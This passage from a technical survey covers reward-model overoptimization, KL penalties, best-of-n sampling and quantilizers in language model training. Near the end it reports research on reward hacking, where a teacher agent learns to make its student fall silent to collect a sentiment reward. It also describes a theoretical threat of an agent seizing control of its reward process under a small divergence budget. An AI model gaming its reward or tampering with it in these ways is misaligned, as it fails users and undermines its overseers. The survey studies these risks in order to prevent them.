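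Mroueh later showed theoretically that if the proxy increasingly overestimates true reward as the policy departs from the base distribution, the true gain is at most the square-root ceiling minus a term proportional to KL divergence. The best-of-n law has the same two terms.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and results for single questions are erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it was an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

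### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models made b smaller, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The trend was regular enough to predict the peak score from the proxy's size. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did no better than one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

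The size of the language model mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model's gold score started higher and rose less with optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter model's, but it peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues also used their law to estimate the benefit of retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, adding up their gains gives

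R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

Retraining for k rounds therefore adds b d ln k to the reward, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round add together. The paper did not test either assumption in repeated training.

The study's main limitation is its gold model, which resembles the proxies more than a person does. The curves don't capture any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws may not hold for models that can.

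### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and its score also peaked at a higher divergence. Best-of-n sampling always selects from the base distribution's outputs, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

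Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n sampling, but its gold score then peaked higher. Its larger KL divergence therefore did not make it the worse method.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. At any given divergence, the policy trained with a penalty had a higher proxy score but no measurable improvement in gold score, so the proxy overstated the gold score by more.

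They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization, also discourages updates that move the policy far from a recent version. This slows the growth of the divergence even without the explicit penalty, and it appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

A flawed reward model causes the fall in gold score, but removing it may not solve the problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model, and β controls how far the policy moves from it.

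In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β for each size, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Runs with a small β often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

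Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The data therefore confirm the peak and the role of the square root, but they don't show which law is right.

In contrast to the earlier study, the 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference model and overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest model was much more robust. This is probably because the language model also serves as the reward model in direct methods, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models are more resistant to overoptimization.

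Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how few answers the comparisons cover. Many policies fit the same comparisons equally well, and some give high probability to answers that nobody compared. In a toy problem with a single comparison, all three methods moved probability onto such answers.

### Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson sampling

Best-of-n sampling can only be adjusted in whole steps, and even n = 2 always keeps the higher-scoring output. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) adds a continuous parameter, β. The method draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward. A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n sampling, and a very large one gives the base distribution. As n grows, the result approaches the KL-regularized policy with the same β, and the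 divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

This matters when rewards are unevenly spaced. One of their examples has three outputs with base probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-10 sampling has an expected reward of 0.42 and a divergence of 1.23 nats, while a KL-regularized policy reaches the same reward with 0.76 nats. Best-of-10 is wasteful here because it raises the second output from 20% to 54%, although that output is worth little more than the first. The KL-regularized policy lowers it to 17% and puts 47% on the best output. Ordinary best-of-n sampling matches the KL-regularized policy's reward for a given divergence only at about n = 50.

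*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduced Best-of-Poisson sampling, which generates a random number of outputs, equal to one plus a Poisson variable, and keeps the best. A developer can set the average number of outputs to any value above one. If the reward is an output's percentile, the method's divergence is at most 0.007 nats above that of the KL-regularized policy with the same expected reward.

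Percentiles also allow a comparison with quantilizers. The average percentile of a method's outputs is its win rate, the probability that one of them outscores a random output from the base distribution. Best-of-n sampling has a win rate of at most n/(n + 1), because the random output is as likely as any of the n samples to be the best of all n + 1. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a procedure that keeps drawing until an output passes a reward threshold. It produces the same distribution as a quantilizer and has a win rate of 1 − q/2. In the table, every method has a win rate of 10/11, or about 91%, and no two outputs are assumed to share a reward.

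| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Average samples needed | Largest factor by which any output becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized policy | 1.398 | found by training | 11.0 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 1.398 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.403 | 10 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.18 | 1.705 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The quantilizer is the worst of the four by KL divergence, but it needs the fewest samples. It also raises the probability of a rare, high-scoring catastrophe the least, as in the help desk example.

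### Choosing a setting when the reward is flawed

Khalaf and colleagues also propose a way to find the peak in true reward. They state a theorem that, as best-of-n or best-of-Poisson sampling gets stronger, true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. A developer who has true scores for a sample of outputs can then search for the turning point and set n there.

In the theorem, this holds for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward at percentile u is u − u¹⁰ + ½u¹⁰⁰, which rises, drops among high scorers and recovers at the very top. The expected true reward of best-of-n sampling then changes direction twice as n grows, with values of 0.53 at n = 3, 0.31 at n = 50 and 0.46 at n = 1,000. The claim is safe when true reward has a single peak along the proxy's ranking. Otherwise, a search could stop at the wrong place.

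Soft best-of-n sampling works well when the proxy is wrong only for the highest-scoring responses. In one experiment, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt, and the researchers made the proxy misleading for the top-scoring 5%. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen β got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n sampling. In other runs, the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, and the best setting left the base distribution unchanged.

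Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study how much true reward can be lost by optimizing a flawed proxy in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*. They first show that the divergence of soft best-of-n sampling stays bounded however many samples it draws. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β = 0.5, the divergence stays below 2 nats. By the same calculation, no output becomes more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely, which is a cap like a quantilizer's.

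Their main result limits the regret, the difference between the highest true reward available and what the method earns. With rewards between 0 and 1, the limit for soft best-of-n sampling has three parts:

- the proxy's typical error, multiplied by √C + √C′, where 1/C is the base probability of the outputs with the highest true reward and 1/C′ that of the outputs the proxy ranks highest
- a cost for drawing too few samples, which shrinks towards zero as n grows
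- a cost for choosing softly, β ln C

Ordinary best-of-n sampling removes the loss from soft selection, but it replaces the proxy's typical error with its largest error on any output. Soft selection can therefore help when the proxy is badly wrong about a few outputs, but it only lowers reward when the proxy is accurate. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, a weak reward model made ordinary best-of-n sampling worse at large n, and soft selection reduced this decline.

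The guarantee is weak for rare outputs. If the best output and the output the proxy scores highest each have a base probability of one in a million, the bound on regret is 2,000 times the proxy's typical error. If that error is above 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret.

### Long outputs

In theory, best-of-n sampling and KL-constrained reinforcement learning produce similar policies when outputs are long. An earlier result covered texts whose tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time) are independent. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended it to texts in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, assuming that the total reward is a sum of local rewards. If reinforcement learning has a budget of δ nats per token, and best-of-n draws n = exp(mδ)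 samples of a text m tokens long, the divergence between the two policies, divided by m, approaches zero as m grows.

They also find that, when there is only one step, the two policies are identical exactly when the reward has a maximum and the probability of scoring below a given level falls exponentially with that level's distance from the maximum. The three-output example above is far from meeting this condition, which is consistent with the waste in that example.

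The number of samples required limits this equivalence in practice. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a budget of 0.01 nats per token requires about 22,000 samples, and a budget of 0.1 nats per token requires about 10⁴³. A million samples correspond to only 12.8 nats for the whole text. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so it avoids this limit and can optimize much harder than sampling can.

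### Diminishing returns and the limits of KL as a yardstick

With normal rewards, doubling the gain takes four times the divergence, and the number of samples needed grows even faster. Best-of-10 sampling gains 1.54 standard deviations, and doubling that takes nearly 600 samples. Doubling the gain of best-of-100 sampling takes about two million. True reward stops increasing sooner. Under the best-of-n law, an extra unit of d adds a − 2bd, which falls to zero at the peak and is negative beyond it. This is convenient for a developer who wants to keep an agent mild, because the first few nats of divergence bring most of the benefit.

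How many nats count as "a few" depends on the method. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the strength of different optimization methods, because a policy can move far from its base distribution in ways unrelated to the reward. Suppose a model learns to open every answer with a greeting that it used to choose one time in a thousand. This change alone adds 6.9 nats of divergence, more than best-of-1,000 sampling does, and the answers may be no better or worse than before. A well-aimed change can have a large effect on behaviour with much less divergence.

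A developer therefore can't simply reuse one method's safe budget for another. If best-of-n sampling peaks at 6 nats on some task, reinforcement learning stopped at 6 nats may have barely begun to improve. The gain in proxy reward is a better common scale for these two methods, although their curves still differ. The developer also needs some measurement of true quality to find the peak.

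## How KL coefficients and budgets are chosen for language models

Published KL coefficients for language models mostly lie between 0.001 and 0.5, and some developers have removed the penalty altogether. Developers chose most of these values by trial and error. The smallest are so low that the penalty can hardly have restrained the model, so the length of training was the main limit on how far the model moved from its starting point.

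### Ways of setting the limit

The simplest method is to fix β before training, but the resulting divergence is then hard to predict. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a target:

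error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 15, the error is 0.5. The limit cuts this to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in 35 updates. When the policy is below the target, the same rule lowers β, so the controller also pushes the policy further from the reference model.

Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL divergence of 6 nats when training a model to write descriptively and 10 nats when training it to write cheerfully. The texts were 24 tokens long, so 10 nats allowed about 0.4 nats per token, about 40 times as much as the same total would allow in a 1,000-token answer.

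*Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) sets a hard budget for the divergence. It rewards a "student" model for correct answers to mathematics problems while limiting its divergence from a "teacher" model, and it bases the limit on preliminary runs that only minimized the divergence. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) instead chooses β using a rule of thumb that predicts the divergence each value will produce. It used values from 0.03 to 0.32 in order to compare policies at equal distances from the reference model.

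Developers can also stop training early, which often has much the same effect as a KL penalty. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) kept the version of each model with the best validation loss, which was usually the version after a single pass through the data.

When training runs in several rounds, developers often reset the reference model, so that each round measures divergence from the model it started with (*Equilibrate RLHF*, 2025). *ARMOR* (2026) resets the reference to the best model so far and links this to long training runs such as that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

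Resetting the reference model between rounds loosens the limit more than the divergence in each round suggests. If every round uses the same reward r and reaches its optimum, each one multiplies an output's probability by another factor proportional to exp(r/β), so k rounds produce the same policy as one round with a coefficient of β/k. With normally distributed rewards, the divergence from the original model grows with the square of k, so five rounds of 2 nats each end 50 nats from the original. The reference is also no longer a trusted base distribution, because earlier rounds have optimized it for the proxy reward.

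### Where the penalty enters

The log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so developers can apply the penalty token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score comes at the end of the answer and the penalty is spread over the tokens. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that both methods have other versions.

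A KL penalty in the reward penalizes each token for the divergence of later tokens as well as its own, while a per-token penalty in the loss usually covers only the token's own divergence. In *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried to improve reasoning without a verifier and found the loss version more stable.

Training also has to estimate the divergence from samples. The plain log-ratio can be negative for a single token, although the true divergence never is. *Logic-RL* (2025) favors GRPO's estimate, which is never negative. But that estimate contains an exponential term. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found this term unstable when applied to whole sequences and used half the squared log-ratio instead. The same β can therefore lead to different results in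 software that uses different estimates.

### Published values

Papers that report a KL coefficient seldom explain the choice in much detail. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers are unusually open about having chosen the KL coefficient, β, "in an ad-hoc way" to land in a range of divergence that seemed reasonable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, compares coefficients by human ratings, which were poor at 0 and 2 and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

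Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a KL coefficient of just 0.001 and says that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points. On that reward model's scale, an answer that scores 0.1 points more than another should be preferred 52.5% of the time.

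*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes using the KL penalty to stabilize training and to reduce answers that score well with the reward model but poorly with people. Meta also rescaled the rewards to balance them against β. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), from Alibaba, states that the penalty was strong enough to offset the alignment tax on benchmarks outside code and mathematics.

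For direct preference optimization, the default KL coefficient (β) of 0.1 in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) became a convention. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) still calls it a standard choice, and *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used it throughout, with settings chosen for performance. *Pre-DPO* (2025) instead tried seven values from 0.005 to 1, and *β-DPO* (2024) adjusts β for each batch of data. *Cultivating Pluralism* started with 0.05 but raised β to 0.2 for one 70-billion-parameter model because it began to end its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself.

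Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reports that the 2025 papers that introduced DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two variants of GRPO, advocate removing it as too conservative for long reasoning. Neither algorithm requires its removal, and *Self-Aligned Reward* (Han, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses Dr. GRPO with a KL term in the objective.

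| Source | Year | Task | β | Stated reason or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 2019 | Summarizing news and Reddit posts | 0.1 and 0.03 | Variety, and staying where the reward model is valid |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | 2021 | Summarizing books | Mostly 0.02 | Ad hoc, to reach a reasonable divergence |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 2022 | Following instructions | 0.02 | Human ratings |
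| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | 2022 | Assistant | 0.001 | Following earlier work |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | Chat | 0.01; 0.005 for the two largest models | Stability, less reward hacking |
| *Qwen Technical Report* | 2023 | Chat | 0.04 | Offsets part of the alignment tax |
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | 2023 | Dialogue; summarization | 0.1; 0.5 | Default settings |
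| DAPO and Dr. GRPO | 2025 | Reasoning | None | Too conservative for long reasoning |

### Runs with and without the penalty

Removing the penalty can lower even the measured reward. *SuperHF* (2023) varied only β in a series of reinforcement learning runs. The average test reward was −2.86 with no penalty, rose to −1.85 at β = 0.2 and fell to −2.13 at β = 0.4. The paper attributes the poor results at low values of β to unstable training. *SuperHF* also trained a model with a different method and no penalty. When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, this model replied that the conversation violated community standards. It gave nearly the same reply to almost every question designed to provoke bad behaviour.

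*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained GRPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.04. Without the penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when the reward came only at the end of a task. The penalty measured distance from the model that had just produced the training samples, so it limited the size of each step but not the total distance the model could move. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own confidence and found that β = 0.005 moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

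Other experiments favour a weaker penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) trained models to find a path between two points. A model trained without a penalty reached 100% accuracy on its training problems, but eventually produced only one path for each pair of points. Adding a penalty preserved a variety of correct paths, but lowered training accuracy and limited the model's gains on new problems. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) found that KL penalties stopped a model from shortening its written reasoning but hurt its performance.

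The best KL coefficient (β) also depends on the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) chose 0.05 after trying four values, starting at 0.01, but a smaller β worked better when training with 70-billion-parameter reward models. This fits the earlier finding that larger reward models withstand more optimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared several coefficients and found that the true reward rose reliably only while the policy stayed close to its starting point.

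A KL penalty can also have almost no effect. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) got essentially the same results with coefficients of 0.1 and 1 as with none, so it used 10 to make a difference visible. At the other extreme, *ARMOR* found that a coefficient of 1 penalized every change alike. It concluded that the usual penalty doesn't give both stability and improvement, because a model can concentrate on a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference model already used them.

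### What a coefficient allows

Under simple assumptions about the reward, we can convert β into nats or odds. If rewards are normally distributed, the ideal policy's divergence is σ²/(2β²) nats, by the earlier formula. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β).

| β | KL divergence, normal rewards with σ = 1 (nats) | Multiplier on the odds of success | Success rate, starting from one in a million |
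|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.4 | 1 in 135,000 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 313 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 99.999% |
| 0.02 | 1,250 | 5 × 10²¹ | Practically 100% |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ | Practically 100% |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 10⁴³⁴ | Practically 100% |

These figures assume that the reference model stays fixed, that the penalty covers the whole answer, and that training reaches the ideal policy. The last assumption fails badly for small β. At β = 0.1, the formula for normally distributed rewards raises the average reward by 10 standard deviations, a level that a random output would reach about once in 10²³ samples. Real rewards reach their maximum far below that level, and training also stops far short of it.

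The table still helps to show when a penalty matters. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to a variance of 1. By the formula, their targets of 6 and 10 nats correspond to β = 0.29 and 0.22, well above the 0.1 and 0.03 they fixed for summarization. In Anthropic's case, a divergence of 100 nats would have been ideal only if the reward's standard deviation were 0.014. Unless the reward varied that little, training ended long before the penalty could balance it.

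In direct preference optimization, β determines how far a model shifts its odds between two answers to fit people's preferences. Suppose people prefer one answer to another nine times in ten. With β = 0.1, a model that fits this exactly multiplies the reference model's odds of the preferred answer over the other by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. With β = 0.5, the factor is 81.

### Normalized rewards and averaged penalties

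GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the ideal policy, because it shifts every reward in the group by the same amount, but dividing by the standard deviation changes what β means, because β then weighs the KL penalty against the rescaled reward instead of the original one.

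For a 0-or-1 reward with success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it widens the gap between success and failure from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)). At a success rate of 50%, the gap is 2, and a β of 0.04 acts like 0.02. At 1% or 99%, the gap is about 10, and the same β acts like 0.004. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the reward, on questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. The version of Dr. GRPO that Han and colleagues use only subtracts the average, which leaves the gap at 1.

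Averaging the penalty over tokens can matter far more. Suppose a 1,000-token answer diverges by 0.01 nats per token, or 10 nats in total. At β = 0.04, a summed penalty lowers the reward by 0.4 points, while an averaged one lowers it by 0.0004. Subtracting an averaged penalty from the reward for a whole answer in effect divides β by the answer's length. Algorithms such as GRPO average both the reward term and the penalty over the tokens, which preserves their balance within an answer but gives each token of a long answer less weight.

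A summed penalty can outweigh the reward when a model reasons at length. At the same 0.01 nats per token, the penalty on a 20,000-token answer would be 8 points, eight times the reward for being right. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) warns that this could stop a model from learning to reason at length, which helps explain why developers of reasoning models dropped the penalty.

### Binary rewards as β approaches zero

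Much of that 200-nat divergence is unnecessary in principle. Let A be the base model's success rate on a question and μ the new policy's success rate. Dymetman shows that the earlier equation relating a KL budget to the probability of a rare plan also gives the smallest divergence that can achieve μ, with A in place of p and μ in place of s. As β approaches zero, μ approaches 1 and this minimum approaches ln(1/A). For a base model that succeeds one time in ten, that limit is 2.3 nats, however long the answers are. Any further divergence comes from changes that weren't needed to earn the reward.

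In this limit, the ideal policy is the base model restricted to its correct answers, which keep their original proportions. Dymetman calls it the filtered model. It is exactly a quantilizer with q = A, so the cap of 1/A on every answer's ratio applies even though the penalty has almost vanished. In theory, then, a tiny β is quite mild on questions that the base model already answers correctly fairly often.

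When β is exactly zero, the objective no longer scores the filtered model higher than a policy that gives a single memorized correct answer every time.

Dymetman argues that real models tend to collapse this way even when β is merely small. A small β puts nearly all the weight on the success rate. A language model can easily learn to repeat one correct answer, but learning to produce all the correct answers in the right proportions is hard and sometimes impossible. So the best policy the model can learn may be very narrow.

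In a small example of this effect, the outputs are sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct, and the base model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can copy the first token to the end only by repeating it throughout. At β = 0.2, three repetitive sequences have 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1, a single sequence has 97%. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the six non-repetitive correct sequences, which the trained model almost never produces.

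A more capable model that could represent the filtered model exactly still collapsed at small β when it started from the base model. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so collapse also depends on the path training takes. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction and doesn't prove that collapse must happen. If it happens, the cap of 1/A no longer holds, and a model that settles on a wrong answer that the verifier accepts may give that answer every time.

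Dymetman also proposes choosing a target success rate instead of β. The matching coefficient is

β = 1 / [ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − A)/A)]

For a target success rate of 90%, β is 0.23 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A developer can estimate the base model's success rate, A, by checking a batch of its answers. A fixed β of 0.04 would set the target at practically 100% in both cases.

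### Choosing β from a tolerable risk

Developers chose β for stable training, fluent text, comparable runs or better scores. Where reward hacking was a concern, as for Llama 2, they aimed to avoid answers that scored well but that people rated poorly. None gave an acceptable level of harm as the reason for a published value. Even the target success rate describes performance, whereas the earlier proposal was to derive a quantilizer's q from a measured error.

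If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a developer can choose β based on acceptable risk. The ideal policy then makes no output more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the base distribution causes a catastrophe once in a billion answers and the developer accepts one in a million, the probability can rise by a factor of 1,000, so β must be at least 1/ln(1,000), or about 0.145. At β = 0.04 the bound is a factor of 72 billion, which is too large to limit the probability of such an event.

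With a 0-or-1 reward, the cap of 1/A can give a much better guarantee. If the base model succeeds one time in ten, the ideal policy is at most ten times as likely as the base model to cause the catastrophe, whatever the value of β. Both calculations require a trustworthy estimate of how often the base distribution causes catastrophes. They also describe the ideal policy, and the collapsed model in the three-token example was far from matching it.

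## Why a small divergence budget may not keep an agent safe

The guarantees described so far compare an agent with its base distribution. For a language model, the base distribution is usually a model that learned to imitate people, and it gives some probability to things that no person would do. An optimizer can find those things and make them likely. A budget can also fail if the proxy reward's errors are occasionally enormous, because an agent can then raise its score a lot while hardly moving from the base distribution.

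### The gap between people and their imitation

Cohen and colleagues compare the behaviour of trusted people, a model that imitates them, and an agent optimized under a divergence budget. Training keeps the people's divergence from the imitator small, and the budget keeps the agent's divergence from the imitator small. This doesn't guarantee that the agent stays close to the people, because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Under that rule, the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third.

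Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The people's divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so training penalizes the error only slightly. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never do. A budget of 1.6 nats of divergence from the imitator would let the agent take the action half the time.

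Even an excellent imitator makes such errors in unfamiliar situations. It has no record of what people do there, so it has to spread its probability over many possibilities, including some that people would reject.

### What an ideal imitator can't rule out

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program that could predict people's actions. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so shorter programs start with more weight, and the weights then shift towards programs that predict the data well. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is a standard model of ideal prediction, although no computer can carry it out.

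Take any event that has never happened before. The theorem shows that once it happens, some policy earns almost the highest possible reward while staying within a fixed divergence from the imitator for the rest of its life. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the reward function and the level of reward to aim for, plus a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. The proof has four steps:

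1. Take any program that predicts people's actions. Add code that leaves its predictions alone until the event happens, then searches for a high-reward policy and predicts that people will follow it.
2. If the added code is Δ bits long, the modified program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
3. Before the event, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of earlier data can favour one over the other. When the event happens, the modified programs still hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight.
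4. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it. An agent that switches to this policy diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, however long it goes on.

If the added code took 200 bits, for example, the switch would add at most 139 nats of divergence. An allowance of 0.01 nats per step reaches that total in about 14,000 steps. The agent can also save its budget by imitating people perfectly until the event, then use it all at once.

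More training data hardly helps, because the limit doesn't depend on how much the imitator has learned. Simple events stop being unprecedented once they appear in the data, but there are always others that haven't happened yet. For example, reaching step one trillion is unprecedented until it happens, and it has a very short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

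A stricter measure of divergence doesn't solve this either. Step 4 limits the probability ratio for every sequence of actions, and a quantilizer has the same kind of limit. A quantilizer earns the most proxy reward possible under its limit, so one with q = 2^(−Δ) would earn at least as much as the near-optimal policy. The weakness is in the base distribution, so it affects both designs.

Cohen and colleagues worry that an agent could seize control of the process that sets its reward and fix the reward at the maximum. The theorem shows that a small budget permits such a policy, but not that training would find it. Real language models are also far from ideal imitators, so experiments are needed to tell whether they share the weakness.

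### The teacher who stopped talking

To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a language model from Mistral AI, played the student and also served as the teacher's base distribution. A sentiment classifier rated each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

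A fixed KL penalty was difficult to tune. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a hard KL budget into the agent, with an extra output that set how much of the remaining budget to use on the next token. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats per conversation and four with 10 nats, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

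With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silent exchanges were short enough for many to fit into one conversation. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it couldn't force silence every time, but it used almost its whole budget to make silence more likely.

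GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the 10-nat teacher better than the unoptimized base model in only 15.3% of comparisons, and the 20-nat teacher better than the base model in 11.3%. It also rated the 20-nat teacher worse than the 10-nat teacher in more than 80% of comparisons.

Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After several empty replies, the base model predicts more of them, so further empty replies add almost no divergence. This is why the total budget matters more than the rate per token. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation and kept the total budget the same, the rate per token halved. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a total budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A developer who monitored only the average divergence per token would have seen an apparent improvement.

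The experiment shows that a small budget can allow a lasting change to simple, unhelpful behaviour. It gives weaker evidence that errors in the imitation caused the change. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base distribution does once in 22,000 times, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from real people than from the model that imitates them, but they didn't measure how often real teachers do this. The reward was also crude, and a better one might not have favoured silence.

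### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

Even if an agent imitated people perfectly, the proxy reward would still contain errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of true value and an error. The risk depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay, as large gains and losses do in financial markets.

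Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policy reaches any average reward you like within any budget, however small. To construct one, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, where c is a constant. Since these outputs all score more than t, they add roughly c or more to the average. If p is the base probability of scoring above t, the divergence is at most about

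(c/t) ln[(c/t)/p]

With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ for t above 1, which gives an average score of 1.5, and let c = 10:

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | Rise in average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
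| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 |

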